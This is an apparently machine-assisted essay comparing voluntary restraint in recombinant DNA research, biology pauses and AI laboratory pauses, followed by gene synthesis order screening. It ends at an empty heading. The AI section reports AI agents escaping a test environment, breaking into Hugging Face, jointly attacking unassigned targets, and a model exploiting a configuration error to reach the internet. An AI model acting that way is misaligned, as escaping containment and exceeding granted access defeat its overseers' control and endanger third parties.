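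Gossip among scientists worked better in Cline's case than at UCSF. It reached NIH within months, and an NIH scientist acted on it. But Cline's breach was also much easier to condemn. He had deceived sick people, and Cook-Deegan considers his violations of the rules on human subjects far more serious than his violation of the Guidelines. The UCSF researchers had endangered nobody, as far as anyone knows, and had done what many of their colleagues wanted to do.

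### What the companies promised

Drug companies did not welcome the Guidelines. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed much of the research, told the House committee about an early meeting between the industry and NIH's director. He said the companies hoped the rules would never become enforceable. They told the director that competition prevented them from revealing their work, and that production would require batches of a thousand gallons or more. According to Wald, they rejected the Guidelines at a meeting with the Commerce Department in November 1976, but by March 1977, when a law seemed inevitable, they had announced that they accepted them. He suspected that they would follow the rules in what they called research and ignore them in what they called production. Wald's account is second-hand and hostile, but the sequence is consistent with the "shadow of hierarchy", in which the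 threat of legislation leads an industry to regulate itself.

That July, every company that Rebecca Rawls of *Chemical & Engineering News* contacted said it was following the Guidelines voluntarily. She estimated that fewer than a dozen companies were supporting recombinant DNA work or had definite plans to start. Her article is archived with a letter by a university patent administrator, Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*.

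Some companies thought they were safer than universities. Ronald Brooks of General Electric claimed his company's work was "several orders of magnitude safer", citing full-time safety reviewers, government inspections, medical checks on employees and the demands of its insurers. Ronald Wiegand of Abbott Laboratories said the rules were easy to meet. Proving compliance took time and money because a company had to keep written records, but drug companies already did this for the Food and Drug Administration. These advantages are plausible, and insurers are the kind of gatekeeper that supporters of commercial self-governance have in mind. But Brooks offered no accident figures to support his comparison.

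Following the rules also required little of these companies in 1977. Upjohn had done experiments only at the lowest level of containment. It hoped eventually to work with the bacteria that produce most antibiotics. That work would have required P4 facilities, which no American laboratory was yet using for recombinant DNA, but Upjohn was not ready to begin it anyway. Abbott had not started any recombinant DNA experiments. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a rule kept it from developing a valuable product.

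Eli Lilly was further along. Irving Johnson, its research vice-president, had testified before the House committee in April. He told Rawls that most of Lilly's work was at the two lowest levels and that possible products included insulin. Johnson worried about bills that would put outsiders on company biosafety committees, because disclosing research plans early could endanger patents. Like several other companies, Lilly preferred a committee of its own employees, some perhaps from unrelated departments such as personnel. Companies were willing to let a federal agency review their plans if it kept the plans confidential.

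Universities had begun to share these concerns. Fornell, who managed patents at the University of Minnesota, wrote that he would rather have the federal health department in charge than Senator Kennedy's proposed commission, partly because the department would treat "the proprietary aspects of our programs" properly. He asked a government patent lawyer to keep him informed so that the university could lobby.

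### The failure to bind industry

A federal committee under Fredrickson reported in March 1977 that no existing law, or combination of laws, clearly covered all recombinant DNA research. The workplace safety law exempted state universities in 26 states and the self-employed. The new toxic substances law did not require laboratories to notify the government about small quantities used for research. The committee recommended that every laboratory obtain a federal licence and register its projects, whoever funded them.

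One bill in each chamber got through committee during the 1977–78 Congress, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a milder bill, which would only have required people not covered by the Guidelines to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on it.

Genentech and Lilly sent proposals to the RAC around 1980, although companies that complied only to avoid a law should have lost interest after 1978. This counts against the simplest version of the view that self-governance depends on the state, but not decisively. Stevenson's bill was pending for part of that time, and a company about to manufacture a drug with altered bacteria had its own reasons to want a public committee's approval. Johnson wrote in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply, and Cook-Deegan agrees that privately funded researchers generally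 did, but neither gives figures.

The clearest breach by a company was of a different rule, which required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve outdoor tests. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California firm, had altered bacteria to protect crops from frost. In 1985 it injected them into trees on the roof of its building without EPA approval. The EPA fined it $20,000 in 1986 and later reduced the fine. In 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, also acted without EPA approval when he injected elm trees with altered bacteria that he hoped would protect them from Dutch elm disease. Strobel disclosed the experiment himself and cut down the trees. The EPA reprimanded him and required a co-sponsor for his applications for a year.

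The EPA's rule applied to both the company and the professor, and both broke it. Two cases are too few to show whether companies or academics were more likely to break it, but they make it harder to attribute the absence of known company breaches in the 1970s to better character.

### Evidence and self-interest in the relaxation of the rules

By 1978 NIH had concluded that the original Guidelines were stricter than necessary. That December it issued a new version, which included a procedure for further changes, and added fourteen members to the RAC, six of whom were not biologists. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 percent of studies used. Many scientists then had to notify only their local committee. NIH eased more requirements in November and exempted most K-12 work in July 1981.

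In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code, with lower containment for most experiments and no punishment for ignoring it. A working group under Susan Gottesman rejected the voluntary part. After months of rival drafts, the RAC voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for Gottesman's version, which remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, over one derived from Baltimore's ideas. NIH published Gottesman's version in April.

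The scientists had good evidence for relaxing the rules on K-12. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, told the House committee that the strain could not colonise the gut even when researchers gave it genes that help other strains do so. The RAC noted in June 1977 that adding the genes for known toxins had not made K-12 cause disease. Researchers at Stanford had tested probably more than a million combinations of foreign DNA with a plasmid or virus, and none had outcompeted the plasmid or virus alone. Curtiss's university had applied for a patent on weakened bacteria for containment, so if anything it had a financial interest in keeping the rules strict.

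But scientists also wanted the rules removed. At the 1977 Gordon Conference, the successor to the meeting where scientists had first raised the alarm, 137 of the 160 participants signed a letter telling Congress that people had exaggerated the hazards. They cited four years without any sign of harm. This was weaker evidence than the laboratory tests, since scientists had deferred the most worrying experiments and done many others under precautions.

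The order of the changes helps to separate the two motives. NIH relaxed the rules first and furthest for K-12, the strain that researchers had studied most, which is consistent with following the evidence. Baltimore and Campbell's proposal to abolish punishment is harder to explain this way, because experiments on bacteria could show that a precaution was unnecessary, but not that scientists would keep the remaining precautions without a penalty. They may simply have thought enforcement a waste of effort once the risk was low. Wright's emphasis on competing interests fits their proposal better than it fits the changes for K-12, but most of the RAC, which still included many biologists, voted against making the rules voluntary.

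The relaxation also limits what later compliance can show, because once NIH had exempted most experiments, scientists had few rules left to break. The informative period runs from June 1976 to about 1980, when following the rules could mean waiting for a plasmid or a better laboratory.

### What a count of breaches can show

Cook-Deegan counts two violations of the Guidelines, at UCSF and by Cline. The number of breaches that anyone finds in a group can be written as

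*N* × *b* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *b* is the average number of breaches in each and *d* is the chance that a breach comes to light. A comparison of conduct needs *b*, but the record gives only the product.

Even *N* is a rough figure. Wald told Congress in 1977 that 86 university and medical laboratories and at least nine drug companies were contemplating recombinant DNA work. If two breaches fell at random among those 95 organisations, the chance that both would fall on the academic side is

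(86 / 95) × (85 / 94) ≈ 0.82.

If companies and universities were equally likely to break the rules, we would therefore usually see a count of two to zero. The numbers changed after 1977, and some laboratories did far more experiments than others, but the count would suggest a real difference only if better figures differed greatly from Wald's.

Violations at companies were also less likely to be detected. The Environmental Defense Fund could search NIH's files on Thomas because he had a federal grant, but the law that allowed this gave it no access to Lilly's laboratory records. Rumour exposed Cline, and company scientists gossiped too, but their employers had reason to stop them. A biosafety committee made up of employees had nobody outside the company to tell.

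It is also unclear whether UCSF belongs on the academic side. According to the 1995 ruling, Goodman telephoned Lilly on 9 March 1977, a week after Ullrich confirmed the clone. On 12 March he met representatives of Genentech, Boyer's company, who offered shares, a consultancy, and money for salaries and equipment. Three days later Goodman wrote in his notes: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Rutter told the Senate that commercial interests had not prompted the use of pBR322 and that the work had nothing to do with Genentech. The judge found that commercial interests tied to Genentech had driven the continued use of the results.

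The race against other academic groups is enough to explain the original breach. Ullrich started using the plasmid in January, and the laboratory continued after 4 February, but the first commercial contacts recorded in the ruling date from March. Money better explains why the researchers kept the DNA and concealed where it came from. Academic and commercial work also overlapped in another UCSF project. Boyer's group made somatostatin, a small human hormone, in bacteria without filing the usual agreement with NIH, because Genentech had paid for the work by contract.

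Company archives could settle much of this. In early 1977 two industry associations were surveying private laboratories because they expected a law, and the survey returns, if they survive, would show how many companies were doing which experiments. NIH's project registry and the universities' filed agreements would show the same for universities. A historian could then sample laboratory notebooks from both groups and check when each laboratory first put mammalian genes into pMB9 or pBR322. Doing so before 18 April 1977 with pMB9, or before 7 July with pBR322, would have been a breach of the rules at a federally funded university and a broken promise at a company that said it was complying. The minutes of company biosafety committees would show whether anyone objected, and insurers' files would show whether the insurers had checked.

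## Voluntary pauses in biology and AI

The teams racing to clone insulin were competing for both scientific credit and money, so we cannot tell from their case which of the two tempts developers more. Pauses are another way to compare these motives, because a developer who agrees to stop gives something up on a known date, and outsiders can often see who carries on. Biologists and AI companies announced or proposed several pauses between 2012 and 2026. If profit weakens restraint more than competition for scientific priority does, companies should pause less often than academics, resume sooner and break more agreements.

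People use the word "pause" loosely. A company that stops its own work after an accident needs nobody's consent and can resume when it likes. Rivals find it much harder to agree on a pause, but an agreement protects each of them from falling behind the others. Pauses also differ in how much people give up. Biologists who promise not to build an organism that nobody will be able to build for another ten years give up far less than a company that withdraws a product its customers are paying for.

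### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two groups of virologists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the NIH funded both. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. The experiments caused a public outcry.

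On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers published a letter in *Nature* and *Science*, "Pause on Avian Flu Transmission Studies". They promised to stop for 60 days any work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, so that governments and international bodies could discuss it, but they would continue to study how easily natural strains spread. When the 60 days ran out, there were still no agreed rules, and the researchers extended the pause without setting an end date. That July, Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded much of the work, urged them to continue the pause.

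The pause ended on 23 January 2013, when 40 researchers announced that work could resume in countries that had set their conditions for it. They asked laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories abroad, to wait until the US government set its rules, which it published a month later.

No signatory is known to have broken the pause, which lasted about six times as long as the researchers had promised. It is one of the better cases for self-governance by a research community, since the signatories did the experiments themselves. But they gave up less than it seems. Both groups had already finished their main studies and published them during the pause, Kawaoka's in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June, so most of the credit for being first was no longer at stake. The signatories also depended on a funder that had publicly asked them to wait. In October 2014, after accidents at federal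 laboratories, the US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses for more than three years, which did not require the virologists' consent.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that a child's descendants inherit the change. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA, made it a practical possibility after 2012.

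In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, head of the gene-editing firm Sangamo BioSciences, and four colleagues published one of the first calls to refrain from editing the human germ line, "Don't edit the human germ line", in *Nature*. They feared that public anger about edited babies would hamper treatments for existing patients, which Sangamo was developing. A week later a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of the organisers of Asilomar, made a similar appeal in *Science*. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with births from germline editing until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the use. Their statement was not binding and left scientists free to edit embryos in the laboratory.

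In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some advised him against them, but none alerted the public, much as colleagues at UCSF had kept quiet about the uncertified plasmid in 1977. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

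The best-known defector from any of these pauses worked at a university. He had founded companies, but he was not selling edited embryos, and he had sent a paper on the twins to a leading journal. He seems to have wanted scientific priority at least as much as money. The court said that he and his two collaborators had pursued fame and profit, without separating the two.

In May 2025, two professional societies for cell and gene therapy joined the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body, in calling for a ten-year international moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. The alliance's members mostly develop treatments for people who are already ill. A scandal over edited babies could hurt them, and a moratorium would not affect any product they sell. Their position resembles that of the drug companies that wanted DNA suppliers to screen orders.

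Other companies wanted to edit embryos. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that a San Francisco start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million for this work, with backing from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it would limit itself to laboratory research until it could show that the method was safe. At least two other start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, had similar aims. Companies on both sides wanted to make money from gene editing. They disagreed about the moratorium because it would close the embryo-editing start-ups' only line of business while protecting the businesses of the companies that supported it.

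The start-ups' restraint so far may owe more to law than to the summit or the societies. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries whose policies they could identify prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial involving such embryos.

### Mirror life

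Most biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, viruses and predators recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

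In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. Some of them had wanted to make such cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards one and stopped.

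This is an unusually clear case of would-be developers renouncing their own goal before any accident or government action. They gave up little, because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take large investments, so nobody had to abandon a nearly finished paper. They also exempted mirror-image molecules, the most useful part of the field. These molecules are attractive as medicines because they resist the enzymes that break down ordinary drugs, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

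The difficult cases lie between a single molecule and a whole cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that the debate should separate the threat of mirror organisms from the benefits of mirror molecules. A stricter limit would require scientists like Zhu to give up work they are doing now, so their response would be better evidence of whether researchers will restrain themselves than the 2024 agreement, which has no end date.

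### The open letter of March 2023

The first well-known call for a pause in AI came from outside the companies that would have had to stop. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

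No leading company followed the letter's call for a pause. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. OpenAI came closest to complying, though unintentionally. Sam Altman said in April that it was not yet training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

The letter differed from the virologists' pause mainly in who signed it. Most signatories were not training large models, so they were asking others to make the sacrifice. The six-month pause would also have come just as companies were turning chatbots into products. It is therefore impossible to tell whether a pause designed by the companies themselves would have failed too.

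Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a different reason for ignoring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument has some merit, but it implies that a pause becomes worthwhile only when models are powerful, which is also when they earn the most and stopping costs a company the most.

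### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that right after the break-in the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let those runs resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run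 was still on hold when the post appeared, as was much of the work on Astra.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It published a figure only for monitoring, which added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune (2026) reported a new rule that staff must pause the training run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

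No rival joined OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI had already lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without the pause it would have lost even more of its researchers. If Freedman is right, employees were acting as a kind of gatekeeper, because an AI company needs scarce specialists much as a DNA manufacturer needs its largest customers.

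The interruption to sales was short. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and that demand for it was straining the company's computers. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save capacity for existing customers, not for safety reasons.

The second pause began on 20 September, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The model had reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. The pause ended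 on 1 October, after OpenAI had investigated and closed the gap, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

During that pause OpenAI made what looks like a larger sacrifice. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that the company had dropped a planned release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits its users set. EconoTimes names GPT-6.1 Astra as one of the models OpenAI held back. A model that is almost ready for sale would bring rewards much sooner than a mirror bacterium would. Still, OpenAI gave up none of its current income, since customers could go on paying for GPT-6 Astra. It lost only some weeks of improvement to the product, because it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

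These pauses count against a simple version of the claim that the pursuit of profit prevents companies from restraining themselves, because OpenAI stopped twice within a few months, during an intense race, when no law required it to. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since a model that breaks out of a test endangers its developer first, by exposing the company's systems and inviting lawsuits. The chemical companies in Responsible Care similarly reduced accidents in their own plants but not the pollution that drifted over their neighbours. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough.

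### Amodei's proposal and its reception

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, between OpenAI's two pauses. He had changed his mind since 2023 because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked together to attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

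Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators access, but not to the other two steps. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

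Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. According to Siddiqui, Altman had already raised a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting. In an interview released that day, he hinted at a pact between companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). OpenAI soon matched the promise on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

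After OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a slower pace of AI development, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their endorsement was an attempt to capture the regulator or an election stunt. The companies did have a political motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to outlaw the most advanced models. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

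Two obstacles would remain even if every executive were sincere. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, as the dress designers did in the 1930s. He also accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers will overtake them. The virologists of 2012 did not face this limit, because leading groups in several countries signed the same letter.

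Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, thinks the proposal fails for a more basic reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public while Amodei, its chief executive, argued for a slower one. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks.

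Altman put off OpenAI's share sale, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic did not delay its share sale. The contrast is awkward for Anthropic, though a share sale is an imperfect test, because a company can go public and still train its models slowly, or stay private for reasons unrelated to safety.

By late November, Amodei (2026) was calling for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, along with compulsory audits and evaluators. Amodei says that Anthropic's evaluators have started work, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He adds that restraint can attract recruits, who tell rival employers which safety practice made them choose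 Anthropic, and that the rivals then take an interest in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not. He objects that a company must stay near the front to lead by example, which makes everyone else go faster too.

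The chief executives were still publishing proposals nearly three months after they had agreed in principle. OpenAI made its own on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would raise these limits as they showed that their safeguards worked. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the company had not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. It also reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors.

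### The pauses compared

| Pause | Who called it | Whom it bound | What stopping cost | How long | Who carried on | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 transmissibility, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | The signatories | Follow-up studies; the main results were finished | A year, planned as 60 days | No known signatory | New rules in enough countries |
| Births from edited embryos, 2015 | Organisers of a scientific summit | Nobody formally | A distant prospect for most | No end date | He Jiankui, 2018 | Has not ended; many countries also ban it |
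| Heritable editing, 2025 | Two professional societies and a trade body | Nobody formally | Little for most gene therapy firms; the whole business for some start-ups | Ten years proposed | Start-ups preparing the technique | Proposed end in 2035 |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists, some of them would-be developers | Nobody formally | A goal at least ten years away | No end date | Nobody known | No end date |
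| Models beyond GPT-4, 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody | The next generation of products | Six months proposed | Leading AI companies | Never began |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Itself | Delays to Astra and other research | Two weeks for the main pause; longer for some work | Rivals, who had promised nothing | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Itself | Eleven days of training and testing | 20 September to 1 October | Rivals, who had promised nothing | OpenAI closed the security gap |
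| Pacing, September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic, on evaluators only | Slower progress, if rivals agree | Open | Meta's chief executive opposed it | No joint slowdown had begun by the end of November |

The table lists no pause by companies comparable to the H5N1 pause, which rival researchers in the field agreed to and then observed. The 1974 moratorium would be a second academic example. This supports the view that profit is the greater obstacle, but other differences between the fields might also explain the contrast.

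### Profit, numbers and the nearness of the reward

A rough formula shows how the explanations fit together. Suppose the first developer to reach a goal wins a reward worth *V*, which is *t* years away, and the developer discounts the future at a rate *r*. If pausing alone lowers its chance of coming first by *s*, the pause costs it about

*sV* / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a pause that lowers a company's chance of winning a $1 billion reward by ten percentage points costs it about $91 million if the reward is a year away. The same pause costs about $15 million if the reward is twenty years away. If all the rivals stop together for two weeks, nobody's chance of winning changes, and each loses only the value of the two weeks' delay, about $3 million when the reward is a year away. Companies that refuse to stop alone can therefore sincerely ask for a joint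 pause, and a company that expects the others to refuse loses little by asking.

The formula applies equally whether *V* stands for money or scientific credit. Credit, however, can be preserved during a pause. In 1940 Gregory Breit could promise physicists that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, which protected their claims to priority. A company that pauses cannot recover the customers it would have won in the meantime. Patents preserve some commercial claims, and Stanford applied for one during the 1974 moratorium, but AI companies compete mostly on what they can sell now.

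The number of developers only partly explains whether a voluntary pause succeeds. More rivals make an agreement harder to reach and a defector more likely. This fits heritable editing, where thousands of laboratories can use CRISPR and one scientist was enough to break the restraint, but it fits AI badly. The 39 virologists who signed the H5N1 letter agreed on a pause and kept it for a year. The handful of companies at the front of AI had not agreed on one by the end of November, although most of their leaders had endorsed the same essay in a day. Adding the leading Chinese developers would still leave the group smaller than the group of virologists.

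The nearness of the reward fits more of the record, since scientists and companies have mostly held back when the reward was distant. Scientists renounced mirror bacteria when creating them was at least ten years away, and possibly decades. Gene therapy companies supported a moratorium on something they did not plan to sell, while start-ups that did plan to sell it kept working. AI companies have so far accepted delays of only weeks. The exceptions are the academic pauses of 1974 and 2012, when scientists waited even though they could easily have done the next experiment. The scientists who paused in 2012 already had the most valuable results. That was not true in 1974, when Cohen and Boyer signed a letter that restricted their own new technique.

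So academics have at least once agreed to delay a reward that was within reach, and companies have not. The reason may be profit, or it may be that American biologists depended on NIH, which could have cut off funding to anyone who defied the pause, while no funder has that power over all the AI companies. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every case so far. Competition for profit plausibly weakens restraint more than competition for scientific priority does, but the pauses do not establish this.

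Mirror life could help separate these explanations if the science advances. Suppose several university laboratories come within a year or two of making a mirror cell, nobody can make money from the cell itself, and some of the laboratories have funders who never ruled the work out. If those laboratories abandon the pause, a near reward is enough to break it even without profit. If they hold back while a company with a product in view goes ahead, profit matters independently. If restraint survives among three laboratories but fails once there are thirty, that should show the effect of the number of developers.

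AI could provide the reverse test. A company would have to finish a model clearly better than anything on sale, then keep it off the market for six months while a rival sold a comparable one and no regulator threatened either company. OpenAI's decision about Astra in September was a small step in that direction, but it lasted only weeks and came under scrutiny from Congress.

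## Whether gene synthesis companies screen their orders

Gene synthesis companies that screen their orders have to spend money on every order, indefinitely, to stop a criminal whom most of them will never encounter, whereas developers who agree to a pause hold back only for a limited time, usually while others are watching. The leading manufacturers promised in 2009 to screen orders, and no law has required them to. Most of the large companies appear to do so, but independent tests have found that screening misses some dangerous orders, and nobody knows how many smaller companies screen at all.

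### What members promise

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which had 23 members by 2022. Epstein and colleagues describe the consortium's screening protocol, last revised in September 2024. Under the protocol, a member's software compares each DNA order, and the proteins it would encode, with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and at least one public database. The consortium builds the first database from national lists of controlled pathogens and has to update it every year. If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or ask more about the customer.

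Every customer must give an institution, an address and contact details, and the company checks the name against government lists. Member companies supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to "bona fide" laboratories in government, universities, non-profit institutes and industry. They do not sell these sequences to resellers who will not identify the final user. They also promise to report suspicious orders.

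Nobody outside a company routinely checks that it does all this. According to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a company has to demonstrate its screening when it joins IGSC but never has to do so again. Customers mostly have to rely on statements like the one on the web page *Sequence Screening*, where Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, the successor to one of IGSC's founding members, attests that it complies and promises to update the attestation if it stops.

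### False alarms and falling prices

Dangerous and harmless organisms share much of their DNA, so screening software raises many false alarms. The simplest method flags any order that resembles an entry on a list of dangerous sequences, including many routine genes that pathogens share with harmless relatives. In 2010 the US government recommended a different method, called best match. The software compares the order with a large general database and flags it only if the closest match is unique to a controlled pathogen or toxin. Neither method helps a company decide what to do about harmful sequences that no official list covers.

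Alarms are expensive because experts have to resolve them. If a fraction *f* of orders raise an alarm, each alarm takes *h* hours to resolve and an hour costs *w*, this work adds an average of

*f* × *h* × *w*

to the cost of an order. Suppose that 5 percent of orders raise an alarm and that each takes two hours at $100 an hour. The average cost is then $10 an order. This is a tenth of a percent of a $10,000 order, roughly the average when the industry wrote its first standards, but 5 percent of a $200 order. Williams and Kane (2023), in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, report that falling prices have made screening a substantially larger share of suppliers' costs, which puts companies that screen at a disadvantage. A company can save money by making its software less sensitive, and its customers are unlikely to notice.

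Free software has removed some of the cost of screening. SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, so customers do not have to reveal their designs. Its developers hope to make human review unnecessary. But software cannot determine whether a customer is honest, so staff still search by hand for evidence that an unfamiliar buyer has a legitimate use for an order. Williams and Kane found that these searches account for a significant part of the cost, and that foreign customers are the hardest to check.

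A company that refuses an order also loses the sale, and EBRC points out that the customer may still be able to buy the same sequence from a company that does not screen.

### The companies outside the consortium

IGSC suggests that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The five founders gave the same figure for themselves in 2009, when the consortium was less than a quarter of its 2022 size, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate. EBRC says nobody knows what percentage of commercial DNA is screened.

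Even an exact figure for the share of capacity held by companies that screen would be a poor guide to the danger. If the largest 20 of 100 companies had 80 percent of the capacity, and only those 20 screened, most of the DNA sold would be checked, but a determined buyer could still order from any of the other 80. Capacity is a better measure of protection against careless customers, who order from the usual suppliers and do not look for one that skips screening.

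The actual distribution of screening across companies is unknown, but Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently. Two large Chinese companies, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), although China has no national guidance on screening.

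Screening still has some value despite the gap. A buyer whom one company refuses has to keep looking, and may leave a record or prompt a report to the police. Obtaining DNA is also only one of several difficult steps in a biological attack. But the gap limits what members can achieve by improving their own checks. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, create another gap. In 2022 EBRC found none on the market with built-in screening.

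### What the tests found

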